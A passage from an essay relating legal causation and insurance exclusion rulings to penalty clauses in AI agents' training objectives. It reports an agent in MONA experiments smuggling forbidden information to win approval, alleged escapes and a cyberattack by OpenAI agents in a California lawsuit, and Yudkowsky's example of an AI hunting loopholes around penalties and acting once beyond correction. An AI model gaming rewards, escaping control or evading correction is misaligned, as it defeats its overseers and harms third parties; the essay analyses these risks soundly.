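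Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have foreseen. An AI agent might predict a fire through a chain of events that no person could have followed, and this standard would then excuse the agent. A standard based on the agent's own abilities would not excuse it, but the judge would have to know what the agent could predict. Courts also hold that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. This rule would partly solve the problem, but applying it to an agent requires evidence of what the agent intended.

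### Intervening causes

Often another event occurs between the defendant's act and the harm. If that event was foreseeable, the defendant generally remains liable. If it was an extraordinary natural event, such as a freak flood, it is a superseding cause and the defendant is not liable.

When the parcel left half an hour late and reached the bridge after a storm had closed it, the delay and the storm both passed the but-for test. A court that asked which of them was the proximate cause would sensibly penalise the agent if the agent should have expected such a storm, and excuse it otherwise.

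The rules are more complicated when the later event is another person's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on causation in law lists the conditions under which such an act relieves the defendant of responsibility. The other person must act after the defendant, contribute significantly to the harm and be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. They must act voluntarily, not under threat, and from a motive the defendant did not give them. They must also be a responsible agent, which excludes small children and people who are insane or very drunk.

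These conditions address the scapegoating problem, in which a machine gets other people to do the damage. Turner doubted that any concise rule could separate coercion from a person's free decision. Courts can tell them apart, but their rule is not concise, and several of its conditions require the value judgments Turner expected. A machine that threatened or bribed someone would remain responsible, but one that only gave a person accurate information, knowing how they would use it, would be a much harder case.

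### The risk that made the act wrongful

Another way to limit responsibility is to ask why the act was wrong. Suppose a father gives a child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. Giving the child the gun was negligent because it might go off, but any object as heavy would have done the same damage to the foot. The father isn't liable for the injury because it is outside the risk that made his act wrongful.

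The most famous American case on the subject is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Railway guards helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from his arms. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and supposedly overturned scales many feet away, injuring Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court held, by four votes to three, that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the area that the guards' carelessness had foreseeably endangered.

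This test could be useful for a carve-out clause, because the drafter usually knows why they excluded a cause. Imagine that a sales agent commits a small fraud, which prompts the company to audit its accounts, and the auditors find a valuable forgotten asset. There would have been no gain without the fraud, so under the but-for test the clause "profit, unless by fraud" excludes it. But the drafter wanted to stop the agent from profiting by deceiving customers, and the agent didn't get the asset by deceiving anyone. A judge who knew the clause's purpose could allow the gain. The drafter would still have to record that purpose, and people can describe a purpose, like a harm, broadly or narrowly.

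### When the evidence runs out

A court must reach a decision even if nobody can find out what happened. It does so using the burden of proof, a rule about who loses if the evidence is inadequate. In a negligence case, the claimant must normally show that the defendant's act probably caused the harm, not just that it could have.

In litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that some parents blamed for birth defects, a federal court required evidence that the drug at least doubled the risk. The reason is arithmetical. If exposure multiplies the rate of a harm by R, and every extra case is due to the exposure, then the share of exposed cases that it caused is:

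(R − 1)/R

This is more than one half only if R is more than 2. If R is 1.5, the exposure caused a third of the exposed victims' injuries, but no victim can show that it probably caused theirs. An overseer who used this rule to score an agent would let it as much as double the accident rate without any penalty.

Courts sometimes require defendants to prove that they did not cause the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it. The California court required each hunter to prove that he had not, and since neither could, both were liable. Overseers could treat two AI agents the same way if one had corrupted a shared file and the records did not show which.

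DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, had injured daughters of women who took it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant didn't know which of about 200 companies had made the pills her mother took. California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and divided the damages according to each company's share. A company with a tenth of the market would pay about a tenth of each claim. It would pay many people it hadn't injured, but its total bill would roughly match the harm it had done.

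Many courts have rejected this approach or confined it to DES, but it may suit AI training better. A training penalty is meant to shape behaviour, and nobody has a right to the correct verdict in a particular episode. If there is a one in three chance that the agent caused a late delivery, a penalty of 4/3 is the right size on average, whereas requiring proof on the balance of probabilities gives a penalty of 0 every time.

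The wording of the exclusion also decides who bears the burden of proof. If nobody can establish the cause, "−4 unless the storm caused it" penalises the agent, whereas "−4 only if the agent caused it" excuses it. European air passenger law puts the burden on the airline, which has the flight records. An AI agent's operator usually has the relevant records too, and if missing records count against the agent, the operator has a reason to keep complete ones.

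### Common sense or policy

Drafters who want to copy courts need to know how courts decide causes, and legal scholars disagree about that. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré argue that courts rely on distinctions people make in ordinary life. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but people call the match the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. Hart and Honoré think this distinction is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. The rules on intervening causes support their view, because people outside court also tend to stop tracing responsibility back at a free, deliberate act or a freak coincidence.

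The legal realists, who explained judges' decisions by policy more than by doctrine, took the opposite view. Leon Green argued from the 1920s that only the first stage is about causation, and that "proximate" is a label for a decision about who should pay. Swisher reports that most American courts and commentators now agree. In 2010 the American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, renamed the doctrine "scope of liability" for this reason. Wex Malone found that the first stage also involves value judgments, through its rules of proof. In *Summers*, for example, the court shifted the burden of proof partly because both hunters had been careless.

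Some rulings are hard to explain as common sense. DES may have harmed the granddaughters of women who took it, but New York's highest court allowed claims only from the women themselves and from children exposed in the womb. The judges acknowledged that the effects could last for generations, but said they had a duty to keep liability "within manageable limits". In another case, a badly moored ship drifted down the Buffalo River, struck a second ship, and knocked down a bridge, which blocked the river and flooded the land along it. The landowners won. Companies whose cargo could not get past the wreckage lost because the court found their losses unforeseeable, though anyone who could foresee the blockage could surely foresee that it would stop ships.

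The realists seem to be right about these cases. But in both, the courts were deciding how far to extend liability for losses that spread widely from one event. Disputes about carve-out clauses are more often about which of two events produced a single loss, and the ordinary idea of a cause may have more influence on how courts decide them.

If Hart and Honoré are right, the principles exist before the dispute does. A drafter could try to write them into the objective in advance, or train a model on people's causal judgments and use it to apply the clause. If the realists are right, a model trained on court decisions would learn policies that courts adopted for reasons irrelevant to training an agent, such as limiting the number of claimants.

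In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright describes three proposals from scholars who want to reduce the role of causation: drop the concept and appeal directly to social goals, redefine it in terms of those goals, or keep the word as useful rhetoric. Only the first two could help someone drafting an objective, because rhetoric doesn't give a program a rule to follow. Richard Posner, for example, would place responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost. An overseer could write that rule into an objective today, but it would assign responsibility based on costs instead of on what caused the loss.

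### Millions of verdicts

Courts decide relatively few cases, often years after the event, and they give reasons that a higher court can review. Training an agent requires many verdicts quickly. If a training run had a million episodes and one in a hundred raised a dispute about causes, a person who spent an hour on each would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

People could judge a random sample of one in a thousand disputes and multiply the penalty of 4 by a thousand, which would keep the average penalty the same. But an agent learns slowly from rare, enormous penalties, and ten verdicts would give it very little to learn from.

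An AI judge could decide all 10,000 disputes, and would probably be more consistent than the judges in the two *Wagon Mound* cases. But consistency can be a weakness in training. Mistakes vary from one jury to the next, whereas a single model is likely to repeat its own, and training reinforces whatever behaviour those repeated mistakes favour. If the judge blamed the weather too readily, for instance, an agent could learn to send parcels out late whenever it rained. A carrier that goes to court once a decade has no such chance to learn where the judge is lenient.

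Unlike a court, an AI judge would also have no opposing party to look for evidence and challenge the agent's account. During training, the judge might see only the agent's own record of what it did. Designers could assign a second model to argue against the agent, but that model would need access to evidence the agent had not produced.

Appeals would be harder to replace. A higher court can reverse a verdict and order the money returned, but a verdict used in training has already changed the agent by the time anyone reviews it, and undoing the change means retraining from an earlier version. The AI judge could write an opinion for every verdict, but nobody would read 10,000 opinions. Human panels could rehear a sample of cases, which would catch the mistakes there that people can recognise from the record.

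Even a perfect copy of a court would be a flawed source of reward, because the agent can influence the evidence and so has a control incentive over the verdict. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with MONA, the agent went back to smuggling forbidden information once its approval depended on real results. This is a reason to use adjudication mainly on the people and companies responsible for an agent, and to train the agent some other way. According to the 2005 entry, the law already assigns legal responsibility only to human beings and to bodies such as companies and states.

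### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that these models "do not behave predictably".

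These two allegations are compatible if foreseeability concerns the type of harm, as it did in the burning-rat case. A developer might have no idea which system an agent will attack, or how, and still foresee that an agent with advanced hacking skills could escape and attack something. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI also allegedly admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although only the incidents before July could count as warnings of this attack.

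*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but if the labs had identified the challenge before July, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

OpenAI could argue that the agents' own decisions were a superseding cause. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines". The established rules favour Bonta. A later actor relieves the defendant only if that actor is a responsible agent whose motive did not come from the defendant, and the law doesn't recognise AI agents as responsible. OpenAI also trained these agents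 and gave them their task.

The court may never need to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was the proximate cause of the damage. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. It is asking the court to stop the practices, restore money that people lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Restoring the money would require linking particular losses to OpenAI's conduct, but the penalties depend on the number of violations.

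A judge can also order a company to hand over more evidence, whereas a program that applies a definition of cause has to work with the facts it receives. In this dispute, for example, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

### A causal exclusion in California's AI law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also writes a causal exclusion into the state's law on frontier AI. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of several things in that incident, such as helping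 to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The definition excludes harm that a model and other software cause together, provided that the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This wording implies that a model can cause harm without contributing to it materially, so the exclusion depends on how much the model contributed. But the California Legislature did not define "materially contribute". Suppose hackers use a model to write one of the twenty programs in an attack that does $2 billion of damage, and they could have written that program themselves in a week. The model made some difference, but the statute gives no test for whether that difference was material. A court might borrow the substantial factor rule, under which almost any real contribution would count, or it might require more.

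New York legislators considered a stricter causal test. The RAISE Act, while still a bill, covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A judge would still have to decide the example of the twenty programs under either phrase.

In California, the developer is the first to decide whether its model materially contributed to a harm. It must report harm from a catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it decides that its model did not materially contribute, it has no duty to report on this ground, though it may on another, for example if it lost control of the model and someone was hurt. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. If none of them comes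 forward, no official will have a reason to question the developer's view of what caused the harm.

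## How insurance disputes over excluded causes are decided

Insurers promise to pay for a loss unless an excluded cause produced it. Courts have been interpreting that promise for more than a century, so insurance is probably the longest practical test of carve-out clauses. An insurer that refuses a claim makes the first decision about cause, as a Californian developer does when it judges whether its model contributed to a disaster. The difference is that the policyholder, who may have lost a house, has a strong reason to contest the decision.

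Under the exact definitions of cause, the drafter still has to decide what should happen when the excluded cause and another cause both produced the outcome. Insurance law has several conflicting answers to this question.

Knutsen (2010), in *Confusion About Causation in Insurance*, calls disputes over several causes "the most costly, inefficient, tortured and unpredictable of insurance cases". Yet they ought to be easier to decide than negligence cases. Knutsen points out that a negligence court looks for someone to blame, whereas an insurance court only has to find out what happened and whether the policy covers it. Deciding a training reward is similar, since the reward is either given for an outcome or withheld.

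### Four rules for one loss

Concurrent causes are two or more causes that together or separately produce the same loss. When the policy covers one of them and excludes another, courts use one of four rules:

- The predominant cause decides. The insurer pays if the strongest cause is covered and refuses if it is excluded. About three-fifths of American states follow this rule, by a count from 1998 that Knutsen cites.
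- Any covered cause is enough, whatever else contributed.
- The exclusion wins if the two causes had about equal force.
- Any excluded contribution defeats the claim. This rule usually comes from the policy itself, through an anti-concurrent causation clause.

Scholars have also suggested apportionment, which divides the payment according to how much each cause contributed. No jurisdiction had adopted it by 2010, according to Knutsen.

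Suppose a hurricane drives wind and floodwater against a house at the same moment. The house collapses, though neither force would have brought it down alone, and the loss is $100,000. The policy covers wind and excludes flood. Engineers for both sides agree on how much of the force came from the wind. The insurer would then pay:

| Rule | Wind 90% | Wind 55% | Wind 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predominant cause decides | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
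| Any covered cause is enough | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The exclusion wins between about equal causes | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Any excluded contribution defeats the claim | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Apportionment | $90,000 | $55,000 | $20,000 |

Each column describes one set of undisputed facts, and in every column the payment ranges from nothing to the full loss depending on which of the four rules applies. The but-for test doesn't help choose between the rules, because wind and water both pass it in all three columns. A better definition of cause wouldn't help much either, because the parties already agree on what the causes were.

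### Choosing the strongest cause

In California, under two decisions, *Sabella* and *Garvey*, coverage depends on the predominant cause of the loss. This is the cause with the greatest effect, which need not be the last one before the loss. Courts therefore have to rank the causes, and they rank them differently on similar facts.

Knutsen describes two cases from Oklahoma in which the insurance policy excluded damage from "earth movement". In 2005 a state court decided that the dominant cause of a homeowner's loss was the erosion of sand under the house, so the exclusion did not apply. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied the exclusion to another homeowner's loss because it decided that the dominant cause was movement of the ground under the house.

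Nebraska's highest court reached different conclusions about the cause of two livestock losses that both began with a windstorm. In 1971 it considered cattle that the wind had driven onto ice, where they fell through and drowned. The court attributed the loss to the collapse of the ice, which the policy excluded. In 1995 it considered pigs that had caught a virus carried by a windstorm, and held that the wind was the proximate cause.

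Knutsen argues that when a loss needed both causes, there is no dominant cause. In an Ontario accident, for example, a worker clearing a site left the heavy base of a road sign on an air compressor, then towed the compressor away. The base flew off and hit a school bus, killing one child and seriously injuring three. The worker's business policy covered careless clearing of the site but excluded driving, and a separate motor policy covered driving. The base would not have hit the bus if either the careless clearing or the driving had not happened.

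If exclusions always took priority, the business insurer could refuse to pay because of the driving, and the motor insurer could refuse because its policy didn't cover clearing a site. Neither the worker nor the children could then recover anything, even though the worker had insured against both causes. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the case in 2001 and adopted the rule that a loss is covered if any of its causes is covered.

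California's Supreme Court had introduced that rule in *Partridge* (1973). Partridge had filed down the trigger of a pistol so that it would fire at the slightest touch. He had the pistol with him in a truck when the truck hit a bump and the pistol went off, injuring a passenger. The court held that the filed trigger and the careless driving had both caused the injury, so Partridge's home insurer and the motor insurer both had to pay.

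In *Garvey* (1989), the same court confined the *Partridge* rule to liability insurance, which pays for harm the policyholder does to others. It kept the predominant-cause rule for property insurance because causes of property damage usually act one after another, and an engineer can often tell what damage each one did. In a liability claim, two careless acts often combine to cause a single injury that can't be divided between them.

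The *Partridge* rule can make an exclusion meaningless. Most losses have many causes, and a policyholder with broad cover can usually find one that the insurer didn't exclude. An agent's objective has the same problem if any excusing cause cancels a penalty, because an agent that does many things in a changing world will usually have an excuse.

### A bomb dropped in 1942

English courts also look for the predominant cause, but if a covered cause and an excluded cause are equally strong, the exclusion applies. This rule comes from *Wayne Tank* (1973), a case about a factory fire. The fire was caused by defective equipment, which the policy excluded, and by an employee carelessly leaving the factory unattended, which it covered. Two of the three judges thought the equipment was the dominant cause. All three agreed that the exclusion would apply even if the causes were equally strong, because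 the insurer had never agreed to carry the excluded risk.

The rule applies only to causes that the policy excludes. If the policy covers one cause and doesn't mention the other, the insurer pays. An English court ruled this way on a yacht lost through a combination of rough seas, which the policy covered, and faulty design, which it didn't mention.

A court used the tie rule to decide a claim over a 1,000-kilogram bomb that German aircraft dropped on farmland outside Exeter in 1942. The bomb did not explode, and builders unearthed it in February 2021 about 200 metres from some University of Exeter halls of residence. An army disposal team packed 400 tonnes of sand around it and tried to blow open the casing without setting off the explosive inside, but the whole bomb went off and damaged the halls. The university's insurer refused to pay because the policy excluded loss "occasioned by war".

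In *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), the Court of Appeal upheld Allianz's refusal to pay. By then the university had accepted that dropping the bomb was an act of war, that "occasioned by" required a proximate cause, and that the exclusion could still apply after the war had ended. It argued that the detonation was a much stronger cause than the bombing, because almost 80 years separated the two, the halls had not existed in 1942, and the disposal team had been trying to avoid damage.

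The court replied that the explosive had lost none of its power in the ground. The disposal team had acted reasonably, and a danger usually still counts in law as a cause of the damage when someone responds to it reasonably. Neither the bombing nor the detonation would have caused the damage without the other, and together they made it inevitable in the ordinary course of events. The court therefore held that the two causes were about equally strong, so the exclusion applied.

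The university also argued that the buried bomb had been part of the existing state of affairs for decades, so the change was the decision to detonate it. Lord Justice Coulson replied that one could just as well start from the empty farmland of early 1942, in which case the bomb, the building of the halls and the attempted disposal would all be changes. The choice of starting point would have decided a large claim here, and the designer of a side-effect penalty faces the same choice when setting a baseline.

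The weakest part of the reasoning is the finding that the two causes had equal force. Neither would have produced the loss without the other, but this shows only that both were necessary. If necessity alone made causes equal, the exclusion would apply whenever an excluded cause and a covered cause were both necessary, and courts would have no reason to compare their strength. The construction of the halls was also necessary, yet nobody proposed it as a proximate cause. The court seems to have relied on an unstated sense of which events mattered.

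The trial judge had gone further and held that the bombing was the only proximate cause, partly because it is the one that remains if the detonation is disregarded. Coulson doubted this method, since removing either of two competing causes always leaves only the other.

The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) suggests that the result may have surprised the university, and notes that the policy excluded "war" rather than, for example, "ongoing war". The narrower wording might have changed who paid for the damage.

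### Thousands of equal causes

During the Covid pandemic, many British businesses had policies that covered losses from a notifiable disease within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. The government closed businesses because of cases all over the country. Insurers argued that the local cases had made no difference, because the government would have imposed the same restrictions without them. They also argued that the cases outside the radius, taken together, were overwhelmingly the dominant cause when compared with all those inside it.

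The UK Supreme Court, in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), rejected both arguments. It held that every COVID-19 case that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally effective proximate cause of that measure, even though no single case was necessary or sufficient for it. A business therefore needed to show only that at least one case had occurred within the radius set by its policy. By the same reasoning, if twenty people push a bus over a cliff, each is a cause of its fall even if fourteen would have been enough. The court considered it unworkable to weigh the local cases against the rest.

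The businesses won because their policies left distant cases of disease uncovered without expressly excluding them. An express exclusion would presumably have defeated every claim under the *Wayne Tank* rule, since each case was an equally effective cause. Yet a drafter could easily regard "we cover disease within 25 miles" and "we cover disease, except beyond 25 miles" as the same promise.

The court also had to decide how to estimate what the businesses would have earned otherwise. The policies told insurers to base this on the previous year's results, adjusted for other circumstances that affected the business. The judges did not let insurers use this adjustment to argue that the pandemic would have kept customers away even if the premises had remained open. They held that the adjustment must leave out anything with the same underlying origin as the insured event, so the estimate had to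 assume that there was no pandemic.

To reach this conclusion they overruled *Orient-Express* (2010), a case about a New Orleans hotel damaged by a hurricane. The insurer successfully argued that the hotel would have lost its guests anyway, because the hurricane had also damaged the surrounding city. George Leggatt was one of the three arbitrators who accepted this argument, and Nicholas Hamblen was the judge who upheld their decision. Lord Leggatt and Lord Hamblen wrote the main judgment in *Arch*, in which they decided that they had been wrong.

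The same choice would arise for the delivery agent. To work out whether a parcel would have been late without the storm, someone has to decide whether "without the storm" means only that the bridge was open, or also that the streets weren't flooded and the drivers were available.

### The words "caused by"

Drafters can try to choose a rule through the causal words in an exclusion, but judges disagree about even the simplest ones. A sharp object pierced a fuel pipe at a garage belonging to the company Brian Leighton, and the leak contaminated the site and forced the business to close. The company claimed more than £7 million, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Brian Leighton (Garages) Ltd (appellant) v Allianz Insurance Plc (respondent)* (2022), but its policy excluded "damage caused by pollution or contamination".

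For the purposes of the appeal, both sides accepted that the sharp object was the proximate cause and that contamination was a later link in the chain. The insurer argued that being a link was enough for the exclusion to apply. In 2023 the appeal judges rejected this argument by two to one. According to Clifford Chance, the majority presumed that parties to an insurance contract mean proximate cause unless they indicate otherwise. Elsewhere in the policy, the insurer had written "directly or indirectly caused by" when it wanted a wider exclusion. The garage was a fairly small business, but it would have had a broker who understood this difference in wording.

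The trial judge had decided in the insurer's favour, so the four judges who considered the wording split evenly. *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the importance of the proximate cause requirement*, by barristers at Gatehouse Chambers, cites this as evidence that such rulings are hard to predict.

The case shows the risk of putting an exact definition of cause into a clause. Under the NESS test, contamination was a cause of the loss, so the exclusion would have applied. In insurance, "caused by" has a narrower meaning, so the exclusion covers only losses for which contamination was a dominant cause. A program that applied the formal definition would have refused a £7 million claim that the court allowed to proceed.

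### Any contribution at all

Many American insurers have tried to end these disputes with an anti-concurrent causation clause, which typically excludes loss from a listed cause "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence". Insurers developed this wording after courts made them pay for losses that an excluded cause had contributed to.

The clause can bar payment even when an act the policy covers led to the excluded loss. The Fifth Circuit, in *Leonard v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co* (2007), describes a case in which a vandal removed sandbags from a levee that protected a go-kart track from the Mississippi River. The levee gave way and the track flooded. The owner's policy covered vandalism but excluded flood, and because of the clause the insurer owed nothing. In negligence law, a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing often relieves an earlier careless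 party of liability, but under this clause the vandal's role made no difference.

Hurricane Katrina tested the clause on a much larger scale in 2005. Paul and Julie Leonard lived less than 200 yards from the sea in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The wind broke some roof shingles, damaged the garage and made a hole the size of a golf ball in a window. A storm surge, seawater driven ashore by the storm, then flooded the ground floor to a depth of five feet. The Leonards' experts estimated the total damage at more than $130,000. The Leonards attributed about $47,000 of it to wind, but their insurer, Nationwide, paid $1,661.

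The trial court awarded the policyholders $1,228 for damage that wind alone had caused. It also held that the clause was ambiguous and that wind damage was covered even if water had struck at the same time or afterwards. Nationwide appealed despite the small sum because it was litigating the same clause in hundreds of other cases.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the award in place but upheld the clause. It held that the policy covered hurricane damage from wind alone, but not from water alone or from wind and water together. On its reading, if wind took off a roof and rain soaked the room below, the insurer would owe for the room, unless the surge then flooded it too.

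The federal judges had to predict how the Mississippi Supreme Court would read the clause, and that court's decision in *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association* (2009) showed that they had predicted wrongly. The Corbans, who lived near the beach, had claimed $1.6 million for their house and its contents. Their flood policy paid its limit of $350,000, and their insurer, USAA, paid about $84,000 under the home policy, which left nearly $1.2 million in dispute. USAA's engineers blamed the surge for all the damage to the main living area, while the Corbans' experts said that the wind had destroyed the buildings before the water arrived.

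Insurers disagreed about what the clause meant. USAA gave the example of a carpet that is soaked by rain coming through a broken roof and then destroyed by the surge. It said it would owe the cost of drying and cleaning the carpet, but not of replacing it. Nationwide, which joined the case to give its own view, objected that this meant paying to clean a carpet that no longer existed.

The Mississippi Supreme Court held that the right to payment arises at the moment of loss and that no later event can remove it. If wind destroys a room, the insurer owes for the room even if the sea then sweeps it away. Likewise, flood damage to a room doesn't become a covered loss if wind strikes the room afterwards. According to Insurance Journal's *The Mississippi Supreme Court’s Anti-Concurrent Clause Decision* (2009), the court limited the anti-concurrent clause to cases in which wind and water act together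 "as an indivisible force". The clause would still defeat a claim for a house that wind and water brought down together, so the article's description of it as "virtually useless" in Mississippi is slightly overstated.

The ruling shifted the dispute from what each cause contributed to the loss to when each cause did its damage. A policyholder has to prove that a loss occurred, and under a policy that covers all risks not expressly excluded, the insurer must then prove how much of it an excluded cause produced. If the evidence no longer exists, the insurer pays. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a single loss. USAA's answer makes sense if the soaked carpet is one loss and the destroyed carpet another, but someone could equally treat the carpet as a single item ruined once.

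As of 2007, most other states that had considered the clause enforced it, but Washington and West Virginia did not allow it to override the predominant-cause rule, and statutes in California and North Dakota required that rule. Knutsen finds that enforcement can be unpredictable even within one state. Washington's highest court refused to enforce such a clause in 1989 but upheld another clause in 1996, ruling that the earlier case was different.

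Judges have a reason to resist the clause, because homeowners can't easily tell what they have bought. Knutsen imagines an earth tremor that loosens part of a roof, letting in rain that does most of the damage. The homeowner has paid for cover against rain, but if the policy excludes earth movement in any sequence, it covers rain damage only when earth movement played no part.

### What the disputes cost

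Much of the expense comes from searching for causes. Under most of the rules, at least one side gains by tracing the chain of events further back, the policyholder to find a covered cause or the insurer to find an excluded one. Both sides hire experts to separate the effects of each cause. If several policies might apply, each insurer has its own lawyers, and the policyholder may need one too. The parties also describe events to suit the local rule, so the policyholder can present a storm as one cause while the insurer presents it as three.

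Knutsen thinks such cases are unlikely to settle because neither side can predict the result. California's Supreme Court took three different approaches between 1973 and 2005. All-or-nothing payment also increases the amount in dispute. In the example of the collapsed house, a dispute over whether the wind supplied 49% or 51% of the force is worth $100,000 under the predominant-cause rule, but $2,000 under apportionment.

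A clear rule lets people settle without going to court. Knutsen accepts that two of the rules at least appear cheap and predictable to apply. Under one, any covered cause is enough for the claim to succeed, and under the other, any excluded cause defeats it. A court only has to list the causes and check them against the policy. Reported cases also give a distorted picture, because claims that insurers pay without a lawsuit produce no judgment.

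A single test case can also settle many other disputes when the contracts share the same wording. In *Arch*, Britain's financial regulator and eight insurers agreed to put 21 sample policy wordings before the courts. Most of the disputed questions were about wording that thousands of contracts might share. The case skipped a level of appeal, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in January 2021, ten months after the first Covid-19 restrictions.

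The reply is convincing only if the rule stays clear. When courts adopt a generous rule, insurers draft around it, and when the new wording seems harsh, some courts narrow it. The Fifth Circuit gave Mississippi a simple answer in 2007, and the state's Supreme Court gave nearly the opposite one two years later. Even under the strict rule, somebody has to decide how far back an excluded cause can be and still count.

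Knutsen therefore proposes two rules that no contract could override. If the damage from each cause could be separated, the insurer would pay for the covered part. For example, if wind did 20% of the damage, rain 20% and hail 60%, and the policy excluded only hail, the insurer would pay 40%. If the damage could not be separated, the insurer would pay in full as long as one of the causes was covered. The owner of the collapsed house would receive $100,000, even if water had supplied most of the force. An insurer could fairly object that it was paying for a flood it had declined to insure against. Knutsen hopes the rules would push insurers to write better policies, but the parties would still have to argue about whether the damage could be separated.

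The strict rules are more attractive in an AI agent's objective than in an insurance policy, because no court will later reinterpret the wording. With "contributed" defined by the NESS test, a penalty of "−4 unless the storm contributed in any way" excuses the delivery agent for both the two-hour delay and the half-hour delay, while "−4 if the agent's delay contributed in any way" penalises it for both. Both versions avoid a problem with the but-for wording, which could treat the half-hour delay more harshly than the two-hour one. However, the first version excuses carelessness whenever bad weather plays a part, and the second penalises a short delay that would have been harmless on any other day.

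### Exclusions for losses from AI

Around 2026, insurers began introducing exclusions for losses from AI. The older cases suggest that the causal wording of these exclusions will matter at least as much as their definition of AI.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders twice as many batteries as usual, a worker stacks the surplus beside a heater, and the warehouse burns down. The company's policy covers fires that employees start by carelessness but excludes loss "caused by" AI. An English court would ask whether the order was a proximate cause of the fire. It would probably say no, because the order only supplied the batteries, though the insurer could point out that the Exeter bomb also did nothing until someone else acted. If the court found that the order and the careless stacking were about equally effective causes of the fire, the exclusion would apply.

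If the policy instead excludes loss to which AI contributed "directly or indirectly" and "in any sequence", the insurer has a much easier case, because the agent placed the order and there would have been no fire without the surplus. As companies come to use AI for purchasing, scheduling and programming, software agents will have contributed to a large share of their losses. Wording this broad could then limit ordinary fire insurance to fires in which AI played no part, just as an exclusion for earth movement limited cover for rain damage to damage caused by rain alone.

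The company might buy a second policy for losses from AI, but it could then be in the same position as the worker in Ontario. The fire insurer could refuse to pay because the agent's order contributed, and the AI insurer could refuse because a person put the batteries beside the heater. To prevent this, the policies would need to state which one pays when both causes are present.

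## The case for rules that do not depend on causes

When an insurer loses a case over an exclusion, it can rewrite the exclusion, and policyholders' lawyers then look for gaps in the new wording. An AI agent trained under an exclusion could test the wording for gaps in every episode. Sceptics conclude that exclusions are the wrong tool for such an agent, however well drafted. A designer could instead penalise the agent in full for every bad outcome, penalise it for a fixed share of each one, or judge its conduct and ignore the outcome. These rules avoid most arguments about causes, but each has drawbacks.

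### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, makes the best-known argument against exclusions in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital. If designers penalise a method that an agent has chosen, the agent's goal still favours the same kind of result, so its next choice may well be the most similar method that the penalty doesn't cover.

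In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They ban all the prohibited drugs, and it starts looking for a new one. They ban forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it. After more patches it plans an advertising campaign for heroin, and when they ban that too, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later, once nobody can edit it against its will, it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

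Several of these patches concern who gives the drug. A ban on what "the AI" does leaves out a machine it builds or a person it pays. The causal clause "unless the AI caused it with drugs" would cover the machine, the hired helpers and the advertising campaign, but only by counting remote causes. It would therefore also exclude the happiness of a patient whose doctor had used the AI to choose an antidepressant, and it still wouldn't cover the altered brains.

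The argument applies only under three conditions. First, the agent must search for whatever serves its goal, so that when designers block one option it finds another. Second, the options must be too varied for designers to describe them all. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because designers can forbid the centre square and check that no other square works in the same way. Nor does a delivery agent that chooses between five departure times on one road, so a list of exclusions for it could be complete. A sales agent that can write anything to customers does meet the condition. Third, the designers must have failed to specify exactly what they want. Chess doesn't meet this condition despite its complexity, because a program can recognise checkmate and nobody has to ban bad moves one at a time.

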